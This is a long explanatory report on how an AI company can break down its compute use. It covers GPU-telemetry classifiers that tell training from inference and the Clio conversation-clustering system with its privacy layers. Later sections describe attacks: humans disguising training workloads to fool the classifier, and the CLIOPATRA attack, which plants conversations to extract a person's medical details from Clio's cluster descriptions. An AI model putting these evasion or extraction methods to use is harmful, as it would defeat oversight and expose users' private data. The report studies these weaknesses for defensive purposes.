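1. A program reads nine counters on each NVIDIA GPU once a second. They cover GPU utilisation, memory utilisation, memory used, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and the data flowing in and out over the link to the rest of the machine.
2. The program cuts the readings into 30-second windows, starting a new one every 15 seconds.
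3. It reduces each window to 166 numbers, called features. Most are summary statistics, such as the average and spread of each reading. Others measure whether a reading repeats after a few seconds, or how quickly memory fills up.
4. A random forest of 400 trees turns the features into a probability that the GPU was training.

Whoever runs the classifier then chooses a threshold. A low one catches more of the training but also mislabels more inference.

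One reading a second is too slow to follow a cycle that takes about a second, and Kimpson and colleagues needed at least two readings a second. The forest presumably relies on slower patterns and on averages.

Rahman and Tajdari collected 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200. Of these, 867 were training, 352 were inference, and 185 were other work, such as scientific simulation, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. In the main test, the forest labelled 98.2% of windows correctly. For training, its precision was 97.4% and its recall was 98.9%. It mistook 3.1% of the non-training windows for training.

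These figures must include many runs with disguised workloads, although the paper introduces them as a baseline without any. The main test covers 1,396 runs, but only 983 of the paper's 1,404 runs were ordinary. In the other 421, the researchers had disguised training to mislead the classifier. On disguised workloads of a kind it had not trained on, the classifier's accuracy fell well below 98% in the hardest cases. The paper also gives different numbers of distinct workloads (162, 152 and 149), but this doesn't change the accuracy.

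Most staff at a company that labels its own jobs have no reason to hide anything, so the tests on ordinary work are more relevant. When Rahman and Tajdari left one ordinary workload at a time out of the training data, an earlier version of the classifier averaged 97.6% on the missing workload. When they left out one GPU model at a time, the classifier scored 100% on eight of the nine GPU models and at least 99.4% on the other, the B200.

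The near-perfect scores on unfamiliar chips are less impressive than they sound, because the researchers ran many of the same programs on several chips, so the classifier had often seen the program before on different hardware. On the laptop chip, it scored 100% in this test but 95.1% when it was trained on the laptop's own data and tested on programs it hadn't seen. Having less training data in the second case may explain part of the gap. Even so, new programs are probably a bigger problem than new chips, and researchers at an AI company write new programs all the time.

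Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the power cables of one H200 and took 930 five-second recordings at 10 million readings a second, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models that were not in its training data. This is a fairly independent check on Rahman and Tajdari's result, because the sensor and most of the features were different. The results were similar, so the difference between training and inference is unlikely to be a quirk of one experiment, although Gargiulo and Kulp tested only one chip.

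### What the tests don't cover

Rahman and Tajdari's 1,404 runs took about 65 hours in total, or less than three minutes each on average. None used more than eight GPUs or one machine, and none served many users at once. Large pre-training runs last for weeks or months on thousands of GPUs. Rahman and Tajdari expect training at that scale to remain distinctive because it needs so much communication between processors. That is plausible, but they haven't tested it. Large models can also need several GPUs to serve customers.

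Precision is also higher when more of the work is training, and training made up more than half of the runs. Suppose instead that it makes up only 10% of the windows on a cluster that mainly serves customers, and that recall and the false-positive rate stay the same. Out of 10,000 windows, the classifier would correctly label 989 of the 1,000 training windows but would also label about 275 of the other 9,000 as training, so its precision would fall from 97% to 78%.

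The list of ordinary training runs also has no category for reinforcement learning, which is a more awkward gap because reinforcement learning alternates between the two operations the classifier is supposed to separate. A generation phase that lasts several minutes would probably look like inference, and the update after it like training. Those labels would be correct for a company that wants to label operations, and they would show the split within a job that the scheduler can't detect.

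The bigger limitation is that hardware measurements reveal little about a job's purpose. A benchmark program, a researcher's agent and a customer could all send the same prompt to the same model, and the GPU would do the same arithmetic for each. Any difference in the readings would have to come from the pattern of requests. Lei, Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters*, found one such pattern on a university cluster. In jobs that served a model to users, the GPUs had a program loaded but were doing almost nothing for 61% of the time, because they were waiting for requests. The figure was about 13% in training and about 12% in batch inference, which works through a fixed list of inputs.

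The idle share might help to pick out a quiet service, but not much else. Evaluations and synthetic data generation are often batch inference. When Lei and colleagues replayed request patterns from industry, the idle share ranged from 14% to 76%, so a busy service can look almost as steady as a training job. They also grouped the university jobs by keywords in the job records, a method they describe as suitable only for coarse grouping.

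More detailed counters wouldn't solve the problem either. *Wave* (Xu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) uses Nsight Compute, a profiling tool that measures each small program the GPU runs. The paper's code, sept-usc's *Wave* on GitHub, includes tests of whether the counters can expose a false claim about a model's size, with claimed sizes 25% above or below the real one. Rahman and Tajdari report that this profiling adds 1,200–5,300% to the running time, so a one-minute computation would take between 13 and 54 minutes. They also credit the method with 87–93% accuracy, but they describe its task as telling families of inference apart, so the figure is hard to compare with their own. A company already knows the size of its own models, and this profiling would greatly slow its jobs without revealing who asked for the computation.

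### Joining telemetry to job records

To use telemetry alongside job records, a company first has to match the two. On Perlmutter, the hardware readings had no job numbers, so Cankur and colleagues used the start and end times from Slurm to assign each reading to the job running on that machine at that moment.

Lei and colleagues recorded readings from 756 GPUs every second for 31 days. Jobs didn't share GPUs, so each reading belonged to a single job, and the team discarded readings that it couldn't reliably match to one. The collection program ran with little overhead, using less than 0.05% of processor time and producing 20–100 megabytes of compressed logs per machine per day.

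The joined data can correct the GPU-hours before anyone labels them. In jobs of at least two hours, the GPUs had no program loaded for 24% of the time they were allocated, and had a program loaded but almost no activity for another 15%. A breakdown from scheduler records alone would count all of this time as use. Cankur and colleagues found that 12% of jobs with four GPUs never used three of them, probably because Perlmutter assigns all four even to users who need only one.

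A company could then compare each job's tag with the operations the classifier detected. The explanations in this table are plausible but untested guesses.

| Tag from the job record | Pattern in the telemetry | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Training for most of the job | Someone reused a script and left the old tag in it |
| Internal inference | Training and inference in turn | Reinforcement learning that uses an inference engine |
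| Pre-training | Short spells of inference at regular intervals | Tests inside the training job |
| Post-training | Inference throughout | Generation of training data |
| Any | Hours with almost no activity | A forgotten session, or a fault |

Only the first two rows suggest a wrong tag. In the third, the tag is incomplete, and the company should split the job if its rule requires that. In the fourth, the tag and the telemetry can both be right, because the tag describes the job's purpose and the telemetry reflects the operation being run.

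A mismatch can also come from gaps in the reference data. Kimpson (2026) found in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* that legitimate work set off alarms when the reference recordings didn't include it. A company that introduces a new kind of job should expect a surge in mismatches until it adds examples of that job to the classifier's training data.

The company also has to allow for some false positives. A ten-hour inference job contains 1,200 separate 30-second windows per GPU. At a false-positive rate of 3.1%, the classifier would mislabel about 37 of them as training. If these errors are scattered, the company can filter them out by acting only on disagreements that last for several minutes. But if a program is unlike anything in the classifier's training data, the classifier could mislabel it from start to finish. More windows would then only make the wrong answer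 look more certain, and someone would have to open the job's files to discover the error.

The invented job "grid-r7" shows how much the combination could achieve. The hand-written rules tagged it as internal inference. Telemetry from its 24 GPUs should show 16 that alternate between inference and training, and 8 that run inference occasionally and otherwise wait. That would contradict the tag and show where to split the job. But the 160 GPU-hours on the 16 GPUs could still be either post-training or experimentation, and only the comment in the configuration file shows which.

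### How private the readings are

Rahman and Tajdari describe telemetry as privacy-preserving because the counters contain no model weights, training data, settings or code. This is accurate, and it gives telemetry an advantage over a classifier that reads researchers' scripts. A temperature reading won't expose anyone's prompt. But telemetry can still reveal secrets about the model.

The Supercloud results are the clearest evidence. Tang and colleagues used a forest to identify the type of network from seven GPU measurements, five of which are also among Rahman and Tajdari's nine. These results call for caution because the data were sampled about nine times a second instead of once, and the forest only had to choose from 26 known networks, which is much easier than working out an unknown design. Even so, an outsider might be able to tell from telemetry that a company had switched to a different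 type of model.

Telemetry from a whole cluster would reveal more than telemetry from one chip. It would show how many GPUs a large training run used, when it began, how often it stopped and when it ended. These details and an estimate of utilisation are enough to calculate the training compute, which many AI companies keep secret. Memory readings also give a rough upper limit on model size, though serving software often reserves far more memory than the weights need.

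More detailed signals can reveal far more. Gargiulo and Kulp cite attacks that recovered the design and weights of neural networks from physical traces, and others that reconstructed users' text from a mixture-of-experts model's choice of experts. These attacks are a good reason not to collect faster or more detailed readings than the classifier needs. They aren't evidence that ordinary telemetry leaks text, because they needed much more information than nine numbers a second carry.

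Joining telemetry to job records makes it much less private, because each reading is then linked to a named job and often a named person. A manager could see who left GPUs idle overnight. Lei and colleagues anonymised the dataset and let users opt out. An opt-out works well for a study, but a company that allowed it would have gaps in its compute breakdown, possibly for its most secret projects.

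*Penrose* (McDougall, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that gathers detailed GPU measurements without exposing individual users, so that chip designers can learn how customers use their products. Each participating computer occasionally measures one of the kernels, the small programs that make up an application, and adds the result to a local table of counts. It encrypts the table and sends it through Tor, a network that hides the sender's address. An aggregation server can combine the tables without reading them, because multiplying two of the encrypted numbers gives an encrypted version of their sum. The chip designer has the key but receives only the totals.

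Penrose uses the sequence of kernels as a fingerprint to group measurements by application. The participating computer sends coded summaries of the sequence instead of the kernels' names. McDougall and colleagues considered differential privacy, which adds random noise to limit what anyone can learn about a single contributor, but rejected it because the noise spoiled the detailed measurements. In a simulation with 100,000 GPUs, Penrose covered over 99% of applications within eight hours and slowed programs by 0.045% on average. The tests on real hardware used 32 GPUs.

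An AI company couldn't use Penrose as it stands to label jobs, because Penrose deliberately removes the link between a measurement and its source. It also depends on many participants running popular applications. If only one team trains a particular model, the total for that model is that team's data, so encrypting the individual contributions doesn't hide it. The system also relies on the aggregation server and the chip designer not colluding, which would be hard to guarantee if one company owned both.

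The encrypted addition could still be useful at a later stage. Each team could label its own jobs and submit only its encrypted GPU-hours for each category, so that the people compiling the breakdown would see company-wide totals but not any team's figures. This would need more than a few teams, because with only two, either could subtract its own hours from the total to find the other's.

To protect the readings themselves, it may be enough for the company to run the classifier on its own machines, store one operation label per GPU per window, and delete the raw readings after a short time. It could not then relabel old jobs with a better classifier, so it might keep the readings for a small random sample of jobs and restrict who can see them.

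## How Clio turns conversations into categories

A GPU does the same arithmetic whether a question comes from a benchmark or a customer, but the text of a conversation often shows what the person wanted. Clio, which Chan and colleagues suggest imitating for internal logs, relies on that text. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes the system, which Anthropic built to learn how people use its Claude models and has since renamed Anthropic Insights. The published accuracy tests used consumer conversations and invented ones, so nobody outside Anthropic knows how well Clio would do on internal logs.

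### From a conversation to a topic cluster

Clio starts with a random sample of conversations, which Tamkin and colleagues drew in two ways. One method picks whole conversations, so each counts once whatever its length. The other picks individual model outputs and keeps only the latest one from each conversation, which gives long conversations a better chance of being included. Neither method weights conversations by their tokens, so Clio's percentages aren't shares of compute.

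Suppose the sample includes this invented conversation. Mira, a researcher at a company called Larkfield, writes that her script for testing a language model on mathematics problems gives a different score every time. Claude finds that the script picks new problems at random on each run and suggests a fix. Mira then asks for a two-line message to tell her team.

Clio records a set of attributes, called facets, for every conversation. Claude identifies most of them, and an ordinary program computes simple ones such as the number of turns.

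| Facet | Answer for Mira's conversation | What Clio does with the answers |
|---|---|---|
| What task is the model being asked to perform? | "The task is to find out why a program for testing a language model gives inconsistent scores." | Groups them |
| What are the main languages? | English | Tallies them |
| How concerning is the conversation, from 1 to 5? | 1 | Tallies them |
| How many turns does it have? | 4 | Tallies them |

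The task facet is open-ended, and Claude rarely describes two tasks in the same words, so counting matching descriptions would produce thousands of categories with one conversation in each. Multiple-choice and numeric facets don't have this problem, so the remaining stages of the pipeline apply only to open-ended facets.

In the 2024 tests, a small model called Claude 3 Haiku wrote the answers. Its instructions allowed at most two sentences and no names, so "Mira" and "Larkfield" do not appear. Her request for a message to the team is also missing. Tamkin and colleagues checked 200 summaries by hand and judged 96% accurate overall, and 93% accurate among those from ordinary conversations. The main fault was that summaries of long conversations on several topics left out some requests.

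Next, a model called all-mpnet-base-v2 turns each answer into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers that work like coordinates. Just as two numbers can give a position on a map, these give a position in a space with 768 dimensions, where software can measure distances. The individual numbers have no obvious meaning, but the distances are useful because the model has learned, from over a billion pairs of texts, to place sentences with similar meanings close together. Mira's summary should be near "explain why a benchmark reports unstable results", although the two share few words, and far from a request for a soup recipe.

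The facet's question affects which conversations end up close together. A question about the task puts Mira's conversation near those of other people who test models. A question about prompting style might put it near one in which someone pasted in a spreadsheet formula and asked what was wrong with it.

Clio then groups the embeddings with k-means, a standard method in which the analyst chooses the number of groups, k. The method looks for the groups that make this total as small as possible:

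J = Σⱼ Σₓ ‖x − μⱼ‖²

Here x is the embedding of a summary in group j, and μⱼ is the group's centre, the average of all its embeddings. J is therefore the squared distance from each summary to the centre of its group, added up over all the summaries. The usual procedure is:

1. Place k centres, for instance on k summaries picked at random.
2. Assign every summary to its nearest centre.
3. Move each centre to the average position of its summaries.
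4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no summary changes group.

J never rises from one step to the next, so the procedure always finishes, but the result can depend on where the centres start and can be poor. For example, the best way to split the four corners of a rectangle 6 units wide and 2 high into two groups is to pair the two left corners and the two right corners. Every point is then 1 unit from its centre, and J is 4. But if the centres start on the two left corners, the procedure pairs the top two points and the bottom two, and stops there with a J of 36.

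Clio may sort conversations into many thousands of clusters. Anthropic keeps the exact numbers secret because people running networks of fake accounts could use them to work out how much traffic would go unnoticed. Tamkin and colleagues found that k-means clustering worked surprisingly well even though there are no clear gaps between types of conversation. Without those gaps, many of the boundaries between clusters could just as reasonably be elsewhere. As one of several privacy protections, Clio drops any topic cluster with too few accounts or conversations.

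### Names, levels and the analyst's view

A larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reads 50 random summaries from inside each topic cluster and the 50 closest ones outside it. It then writes a two-sentence description of the cluster and a name of up to ten words. The outside summaries help it choose a name that distinguishes the cluster from its neighbours. Mira's topic cluster might be named "Debug scripts for testing language models".

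Thousands of topic clusters are too many to browse, so Clio arranges them in a hierarchy. It embeds their names and descriptions and uses k-means again to gather them into neighbourhoods of about 40, because the full list might not fit into Claude's input. Claude proposes broader categories for each neighbourhood, merges duplicates, assigns every topic cluster to one of the broader categories, and renames those categories to fit what they now contain. Clio repeats this for each higher level. With L levels, it aims for a constant ratio between the size of each level and the one below:

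ratio = (number at the top / number at the bottom)^(1/(L − 1))

If a three-level hierarchy has 1,000 topic clusters at the bottom and 10 at the top, the ratio of each level to the one below it is (10/1,000)^(1/2), or 0.1, so the middle level has about 100 clusters.

Clio might put Mira's conversation in "Debug scripts for testing language models", then group that category under "Build and test machine learning software", and that one under "Develop and troubleshoot software". The top-level category no longer shows that she was testing a model, which is the information needed for a compute breakdown. Similar detail was lost from a real conversation in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, in which a user asked how to reduce GPU use when fine-tuning a language model. Clio's lowest-level category described this well, as technical guidance on developing language models. Its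 top-level category was "Explain concepts and solve problems across diverse fields", which also contained a question about metaphysics.

Analysts can browse the result as a tree or as a map that places similar topic clusters close together. They can also colour the map by another facet, such as the share of conversations in Spanish. An analyst who opened Mira's topic cluster would see its name, description and size, along with breakdowns by language or number of turns, but not her conversation.

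### Accuracy and cost

Tamkin and colleagues tested the whole pipeline on conversations written by Claude, so that they knew the topics in advance. They chose 20 broad categories, such as financial planning. Claude divided these into narrower topics, wrote opening messages of varied length and tone, and then continued each conversation. This produced 19,476 conversations in 15 languages. Clio summarised and grouped them without access to the 20 categories, then used the list to assign each topic cluster to the category that fitted best. It placed 94% of the conversations correctly, compared with 5% for random guessing. Accuracy ranged from 92.7% in Georgian to 95.4% in English.

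Clio had the list for the final step, so the 94% doesn't show that it would have found the same categories by itself. Without the list, most of its top-level categories were sensible, but it put many questions about geopolitics into a category that also covered fixing technology problems. The test with a list is more relevant to a compute breakdown, since a company would already have its categories.

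On a second set of 19,488 conversations about harmful topics, accuracy fell to 84%. Tamkin and colleagues attribute the drop mostly to Claude's evasiveness, which affected both the test conversations and the summaries, but they also mention overlap between categories, such as conspiracy theories and pseudoscientific health advice. This suggests that a compute breakdown would also lose accuracy, because post-training, experimentation and evaluation overlap much more than financial planning and theology do.

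Synthetic conversations are probably easier to classify than real ones. Claude wrote each test conversation to fit a single category, so there was always a right answer. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) estimates that about 10% of Claude.ai conversations span several topics, yet Clio puts each conversation in only one topic cluster. Claude models both wrote and summarised the test conversations, which may have made the task easier still. Real users also leave a lot unsaid, so a researcher who types "same again on the new checkpoint" gives Claude very little to summarise.

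The manual checks on real conversations help fill this gap. Tamkin and colleagues reviewed 5,904 assignments and found that, on average, about 3% of the conversations in a topic cluster didn't clearly belong there. If these errors were independent of the errors in the summaries, about 90% of ordinary conversations (0.93 × 0.97) would have both an accurate summary and a suitable topic cluster. But these checks covered only topics, so a facet that classified sessions as evaluation or experimentation would need its own test.

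Tamkin and colleagues estimated that running Clio on 100,000 conversations would cost $48.81 at 2024 prices: $45.00 for answering the facet question, $3.75 for naming the topic clusters, and $0.06 for building the hierarchy. They assumed one open-ended facet and conversations of 1,000 tokens. For agent sessions of 100,000 tokens each, the same calculation gives about $2,500, nearly all of it for reading the sessions. That is still cheap for an AI company, and analyzing only a sample would cost less.

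A company can try the method without Anthropic's software. *Kura*, an open-source reproduction on GitHub, also summarises conversations, groups them with a version of k-means and builds a hierarchy. In *Show HN* (2025), Phylliida announced another version that runs models on the analyst's own computer, and used it on about 400,000 conversations with Qwen 3 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. This suits a company that wants to keep its logs on its own machines. But the 94% accuracy was measured with the Claude models in the original test, so a company that used a smaller model would have to measure accuracy again.

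### Fixed lists and discovered categories

Grouping conversations can reveal uses that nobody thought to list. At Anthropic, Clio revealed a large set of conversations in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but Anthropic investigated, found that the accounts were working together, and removed them.

In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) applied both approaches to the same 202,590 conversations, donated by 1,252 ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Using OpenAI's fixed list of 24 topics let them compare their figures with the company's published ones. Grouping then revealed specific uses that fell under the list's general categories, including health questions in India and Brazil, translation between Urdu and English in Pakistan, and religious questions in Nigeria and Pakistan.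 The users were volunteers from a site for paid online tasks, so the figures don't represent the four countries, but that doesn't affect the comparison between the methods.

A fixed list is better for measuring change. *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (Handa, Tamkin et al., 2025) used Clio to study which occupational tasks people bring to Claude. Anthropic has tracked such tasks since then, and in January 2026 its Economic Index report added fixed questions about each conversation, such as whether it was for work, education or personal use. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the ten most common tasks fell from 24% of Claude.ai traffic to 19% in the three months to February 2026. That comparison makes sense only because the list of tasks stayed the same. If Clio had generated new categories each time, the share could have fallen just because the categories were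 narrower.

Bagal, Ganta and Chellingi (2026), in *Same Feedback, Different Answer*, measured how much invented categories can change even when the data doesn't. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 the same 1,000 pieces of customer feedback and asked the same three questions ten times each. To compare two runs, they matched categories with similar names and calculated the churn:

churn = 1 − 2M / (K₁ + K₂)

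K₁ and K₂ are the numbers of categories in the two runs, and M is the number that match. If each run returns five categories and only one matches, the churn is 0.8. When the model created new categories for each run, churn averaged 0.765, and the counts for matching categories differed by about 24%. When an agent used stored categories and stored labels for each record, churn was 0.104, and the counts for matching categories were identical.

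These figures don't estimate Clio's own churn, because the model grouped all the feedback in one pass without embeddings. The stored labels came from an earlier classification, and repeating that step could bring back some of the instability. Bagal and colleagues also stress that a system can give the same wrong answer every time.

Evidence is mixed on how consistently methods closer to Clio's produce the same groups. *TriTopic*, a 2026 paper that proposes an alternative, reports that standard grouping methods often score only about 0.72 for agreement between runs, where 1 means identical groups and 0 means no better than chance. *Moving Past Single Metrics* (2025) grouped a set of short texts from 100 different random starts and found the results fairly stable. The content of the data may explain part of the difference. In *Unsupervised Evaluation of Multi-Turn Objective-Driven Interactions*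 (2025), repeated grouping was highly stable on all but two sets of chat and agent logs. Software could group one of these, about insurance, by type of task or type of business, and the other, about programming, by type of question or programming language.

An AI company's logs would have the same ambiguity. Mira's conversation is debugging if sorted by activity and evaluation if sorted by purpose, and k-means might group it either way. Anthropic warns that two Clio runs on the same data will produce different topic clusters. It recommends fixed categories for measuring how common something is, and open-ended grouping for learning what each category contains.

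A compute breakdown would use a multiple-choice facet based on the company's written definitions, with "other" and "unclear" among the choices. Grouping similar conversations within "other" every few months would show whether the company needed a new category. If it added one, it should relabel a sample of older conversations with the new list. Otherwise, that kind of use would seem to have started when the category was added.

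### When the question produces the answer

A fixed list doesn't help if Claude misunderstands the question. *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a pilot in which teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, each wrote facets for about 250,000 conversations. The results were sensitive to how the questions were worded. Anthropic removed one of Oxford's facets because it strongly suspected that a badly phrased prompt had produced misleading descriptions.

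Even wordings that mean the same thing can give different results. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) found that rearranging the clauses of a prompt moved its results by 8 to 28 percentage points. Replacing words with synonyms moved them by only about 3 points, which could have been chance. A company that improved the wording of a facet between two reports could easily mistake the effect of the new wording for a change in how it used its compute. It should keep the old wording, or run both versions on the same sample.

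Uneven errors can also reverse a comparison, one of the risks that *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) examines. Suppose evaluations make up 20% of one team's sessions and 15% of another's. The first team uses a lot of private shorthand, so Claude recognises only 60% of its evaluations, compared with 90% of the second team's. With no false positives, the reported shares would be 12% and 13.5%, and the second team would wrongly appear to devote a larger share of its sessions to evaluations.

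Claude may invent an answer when a question doesn't apply to a conversation. Anthropic's appendix gives the hypothetical example of a facet that asks for each user's attitude to running. If a user wanted book recommendations, Claude might conclude that they dislike running because reading is a stationary activity. Similarly, if a company asked "Which model was this session evaluating?", Claude might name a model even for sessions that had nothing to do with evaluation. Anthropic's remedy is to allow an answer such as "nothing notable", or to use a separate classifier first to select the relevant conversations.

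Descriptions can also make a problem sound worse than it is. Clio's prompts include a slight preference for topic clusters that clearly describe harmful behaviour, which helps a safety team but distorts research. Clio may label legal guidance "uncredentialed legal advice" and a correct answer without caveats "overconfidence". A company that reused these prompts to label its compute should remove that preference.

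Anthropic's staff deal with such errors by revising their questions over several weeks. The outside teams couldn't do that, because every round would have needed another privacy review. They tested their questions on WildChat instead, where they could read the conversations and check the answers. But WildChat contains more casual and creative use than Claude's traffic, and some questions that worked well on it produced misleading categories on Claude conversations.

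Clio's privacy protections make mistakes like those harder to find, because the researchers saw only the categories and their sizes and could not read the Claude conversations. A company labelling its own logs could let a few authorised people read a random sample and compare their labels with Claude's, as Tamkin and colleagues did with their 200 summaries. Mira's colleagues would probably recognise her conversation as evaluation, but she might not want them to read it.

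## Clio's privacy protections and how they have been tested

Clio's privacy layers seem to work well in ordinary use. Anthropic's own test found no private information in the finished descriptions, and outside auditors couldn't identify any users from a large public release. But researchers who ran their own copy of Clio and acted as a determined outsider did extract medical details about some invented users, and the automated auditor flagged none of those leaks.

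### The four layers

Tamkin and colleagues define private information broadly. It includes anything that could identify one person, a small group or a particular organisation, such as a village of 100 people or a business with 15 staff. Four layers are supposed to keep it out of the results:

1. When Claude summarises a conversation, its instructions tell it to leave out names, locations, phone numbers and all other proper nouns.
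2. Clio drops any topic cluster with too few accounts or too few conversations.
3. When Claude names and describes a topic cluster, its instructions again tell it to leave out private details.
4. Claude then acts as an auditor. It scores each name and description from 1 to 5, and Clio removes any topic cluster that scores 1 or 2.

The second layer counts accounts as well as conversations because one very active person could otherwise fill a topic cluster alone. Anthropic sometimes merges small topic clusters instead of dropping them, and it hasn't published the minimum counts. The third layer is hard to check because the naming prompt in the paper has no instruction about private details, but it refers to further requirements that vary by facet and may include one.

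The auditor uses this scale:

| Score | What the text gives away | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One person or a very small group | A named man's argument with his named girlfriend |
| 2 | A specific organisation or community | A website for a named bubble tea shop |
| 3 | A group of a few thousand people | An invitation to visit family in a named small city |
| 4 | Little, unless the reader has a lot of context | Study advice for a second-year computer science student |
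| 5 | Nothing that identifies anyone | The difference between lists and sets in Python |

If Claude described Mira's topic cluster as "Debug model tests at Larkfield", the auditor should give it a 2 and Clio should remove it.

The scale measures how easily the text identifies someone, regardless of how sensitive the text is. One example in the auditor's instructions gives a 5 to a description of a user's severe suicidal thoughts, because nothing in it shows who the user is. This scoring is reasonable if readers know nothing about the users, but it works less well if a reader already knows a few facts about one of them.

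Anthropic also runs a version of Clio for safety investigations, which leaves out the minimum sizes and the auditor. *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?*, a help page for users, explains that staff can link this version's results to individual accounts, and that only a few authorised people can see them. A company that copied Clio for its own logs would therefore have to decide which version to copy and tell its staff which one it chose.

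### Anthropic's own test

Tamkin and colleagues ran the auditor at three stages of the pipeline to measure the effect of the layers. They report a sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations in the text but 25,000 in a table.

| What the auditor read | Result |
|---|---|
| Raw conversations | About 10% scored 1 or 2 |
| Summaries of single conversations | About 1.5% scored 1 or 2 |
| Descriptions of topic clusters | Nearly all scored 5, a few scored 4, none scored lower |

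Of 5,000 conversations, about 500 would have contained private information at the start and 75 after the first layer. By the last stage, the auditor had nothing left to remove. The test doesn't show how much of the final improvement came from dropping small topic clusters and how much from rewriting the text.

Tamkin and colleagues also used the auditor to measure how well the protections worked, so the result depends on the auditor's accuracy. They checked it on 1,237 descriptions, 630 of which contained private details, and it classified 98% correctly. They made the private examples by inserting fictional details, such as names and addresses, into real, harmless descriptions. The test is therefore good evidence that the auditor can spot a name in otherwise general text, but much weaker evidence that it can spot clues that identify someone only in combination. The 2% error rate is also larger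 than the 1.5% the auditor reported for summaries, so the true rate at that stage could be well above or below 1.5%.

In this test, the auditor looked for private details that had leaked by accident. The conversations came from ordinary users, none of whom were trying to defeat Clio.

### Why Clio has no formal guarantee

Privacy researchers generally prefer protections they can state as a mathematical rule. One of the simplest is k-anonymity, which requires that every person in a published table share their identifying details with at least k − 1 others. Suppose a hospital wants to publish patient records with k = 5. Even without names, a 47-year-old man from a small town would stand out, so the hospital replaces ages with ten-year bands and towns with regions until at least five patients share each combination of age band, sex and region in the table. Someone who knows a patient's age,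 sex and town then can't narrow the search to fewer than five records.

The rule has well-known weaknesses. If all five patients have lung cancer, a reader learns the diagnosis without working out which record belongs to whom. The rule also depends on all five patients being real. If someone has added four fake patients to the table, the group has only one real member.

Clio's minimum cluster sizes resemble k-anonymity but don't satisfy it, because the topic that people in a cluster share may have little to do with the details that identify them. Free text also has no columns of identifying details for a company to list and coarsen. "Advice for the only vet on an island" contains no name or number, yet it could identify someone. Tamkin and colleagues said Clio's rich descriptions made k-anonymity and differential privacy difficult to apply, so they combined several imperfect layers of protection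 and measured what private information got through.

### When descriptions quote their sources

*CanaryBench* (Mehta, 2026) measured what can happen without those layers. Mehta generated 3,000 short conversations on 24 topics and planted "canaries" (made-up email addresses, phone numbers, postal addresses and distinctive phrases) in them with a probability of 60%. Software grouped the conversations into 54 topic clusters and described each cluster by quoting representative examples. A canary that appeared word for word in a description counted as a leak.

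Of the 52 topic clusters that contained planted canaries, 50 (96%) had descriptions that leaked at least one. But each description quoted just a few conversations, so only 51 of the 1,835 canaries (2.8%) leaked, and any one person was unlikely to be exposed.

Mehta then added two defences. The software published only topic clusters with at least 25 conversations, and it deleted text that matched the pattern of an email address, phone number, US postcode or canary. Leaks fell to zero. The number of published clusters fell from 54 to 32, but the 22 missing ones were small and had held only about 7% of the canaries.

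That zero is less reassuring than it looks, because the deletion rules included patterns for the canaries. Real secrets don't come with a pattern, and Mehta acknowledges that rules like these miss paraphrases and descriptions. He also didn't test the two defences separately. All 32 remaining topic clusters contained canaries, and if they were the same clusters as before, at least 30 of them had leaked without the defences. So deletion probably prevented nearly all the leaks, and the minimum size did very little.

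CanaryBench is best read as an argument against quoting conversations in cluster descriptions. It doesn't test Clio, in which a language model writes the descriptions from summaries that should already leave out names.

### An outsider who plants conversations

Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, did test Clio's design, and they tested it against someone trying to break it. Their attacker is an outsider with no access to Anthropic's systems who wants to learn one person's medical history. The attack depends on several assumptions:

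- The attacker knows the target's age, gender and at least one symptom.
- The attacker can use the AI service, and so can plant conversations among those that Clio will analyse.
- The attacker can read the published descriptions of topic clusters.
- The attacker has access to the same language models that Clio uses.
- In most of the tests, the target's conversation is certain to be in the sample.

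They ran their own copy of Clio on conversations from WildChat, so the experiments didn't involve Anthropic's systems or any real user's secrets. The targets were 100 medical conversations that Claude wrote from artificial patient records covering 47 diseases. The Claude version of their copy used Claude 3 Haiku for the summaries and, because Anthropic had retired one of Clio's original models, the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the descriptions.

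With 1,000 WildChat conversations and one known symptom, the attacker named the right disease for 39% of the targets. Claude Sonnet 4.5 guessed 22% correctly from the same facts without seeing Clio's output. So the descriptions helped the attacker, but guessing alone might account for more than half of its successes. The attack succeeded more often with other companies' models, reaching 81% with Qwen. The 65% in the paper's abstract also matches the Qwen version rather than the Claude one.

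A more cautious version of the attack answers only when the published text clearly supports an answer. With Claude models, this version was right every time it answered. That makes it more worrying than a guess that is right 39% of the time, which leaves the target some room to deny it.

| WildChat conversations analysed | Symptoms known | Targets whose disease it extracted |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 17% |
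| 1,000 | 5 | 26% |
| 10,000 | 5 | 8% |
| 100,000 | 5 | 2% |

The success rate falls because planted conversations are less likely to end up in the target's topic cluster when there are many others. The bottom row is the closest to real use, but it represents success on only two targets out of 100, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 0.2% to 7%. The perfect precision also comes from small numbers. Even a method that was wrong one time in ten could plausibly get all 17 answers in the first row right.

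Annamalai and colleagues argue that a system has to protect everyone, including the unusual cases, so even two clear extractions are a serious breach. That is the normal standard in privacy research, and it seems right for medical histories. Whether an attack works on 2% or 39% of targets still matters to a company deciding how much to spend on protection. Anthropic's recent studies used about 250,000 conversations each, more than the largest test, and nobody has published test results for a sample that large.

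The first layer was weak even without any planted conversations. Claude 3 Haiku was instructed to leave out identifying information, but 49% of its summaries of the target conversations mentioned the disease and 53% mentioned the target's gender. These rates are consistent with the 1.5% in Anthropic's test, because every target conversation here was about someone's illness and the auditor wouldn't have counted most of these details as private. Claude 3 Haiku is an old, small model, and a newer one might follow the instructions better.

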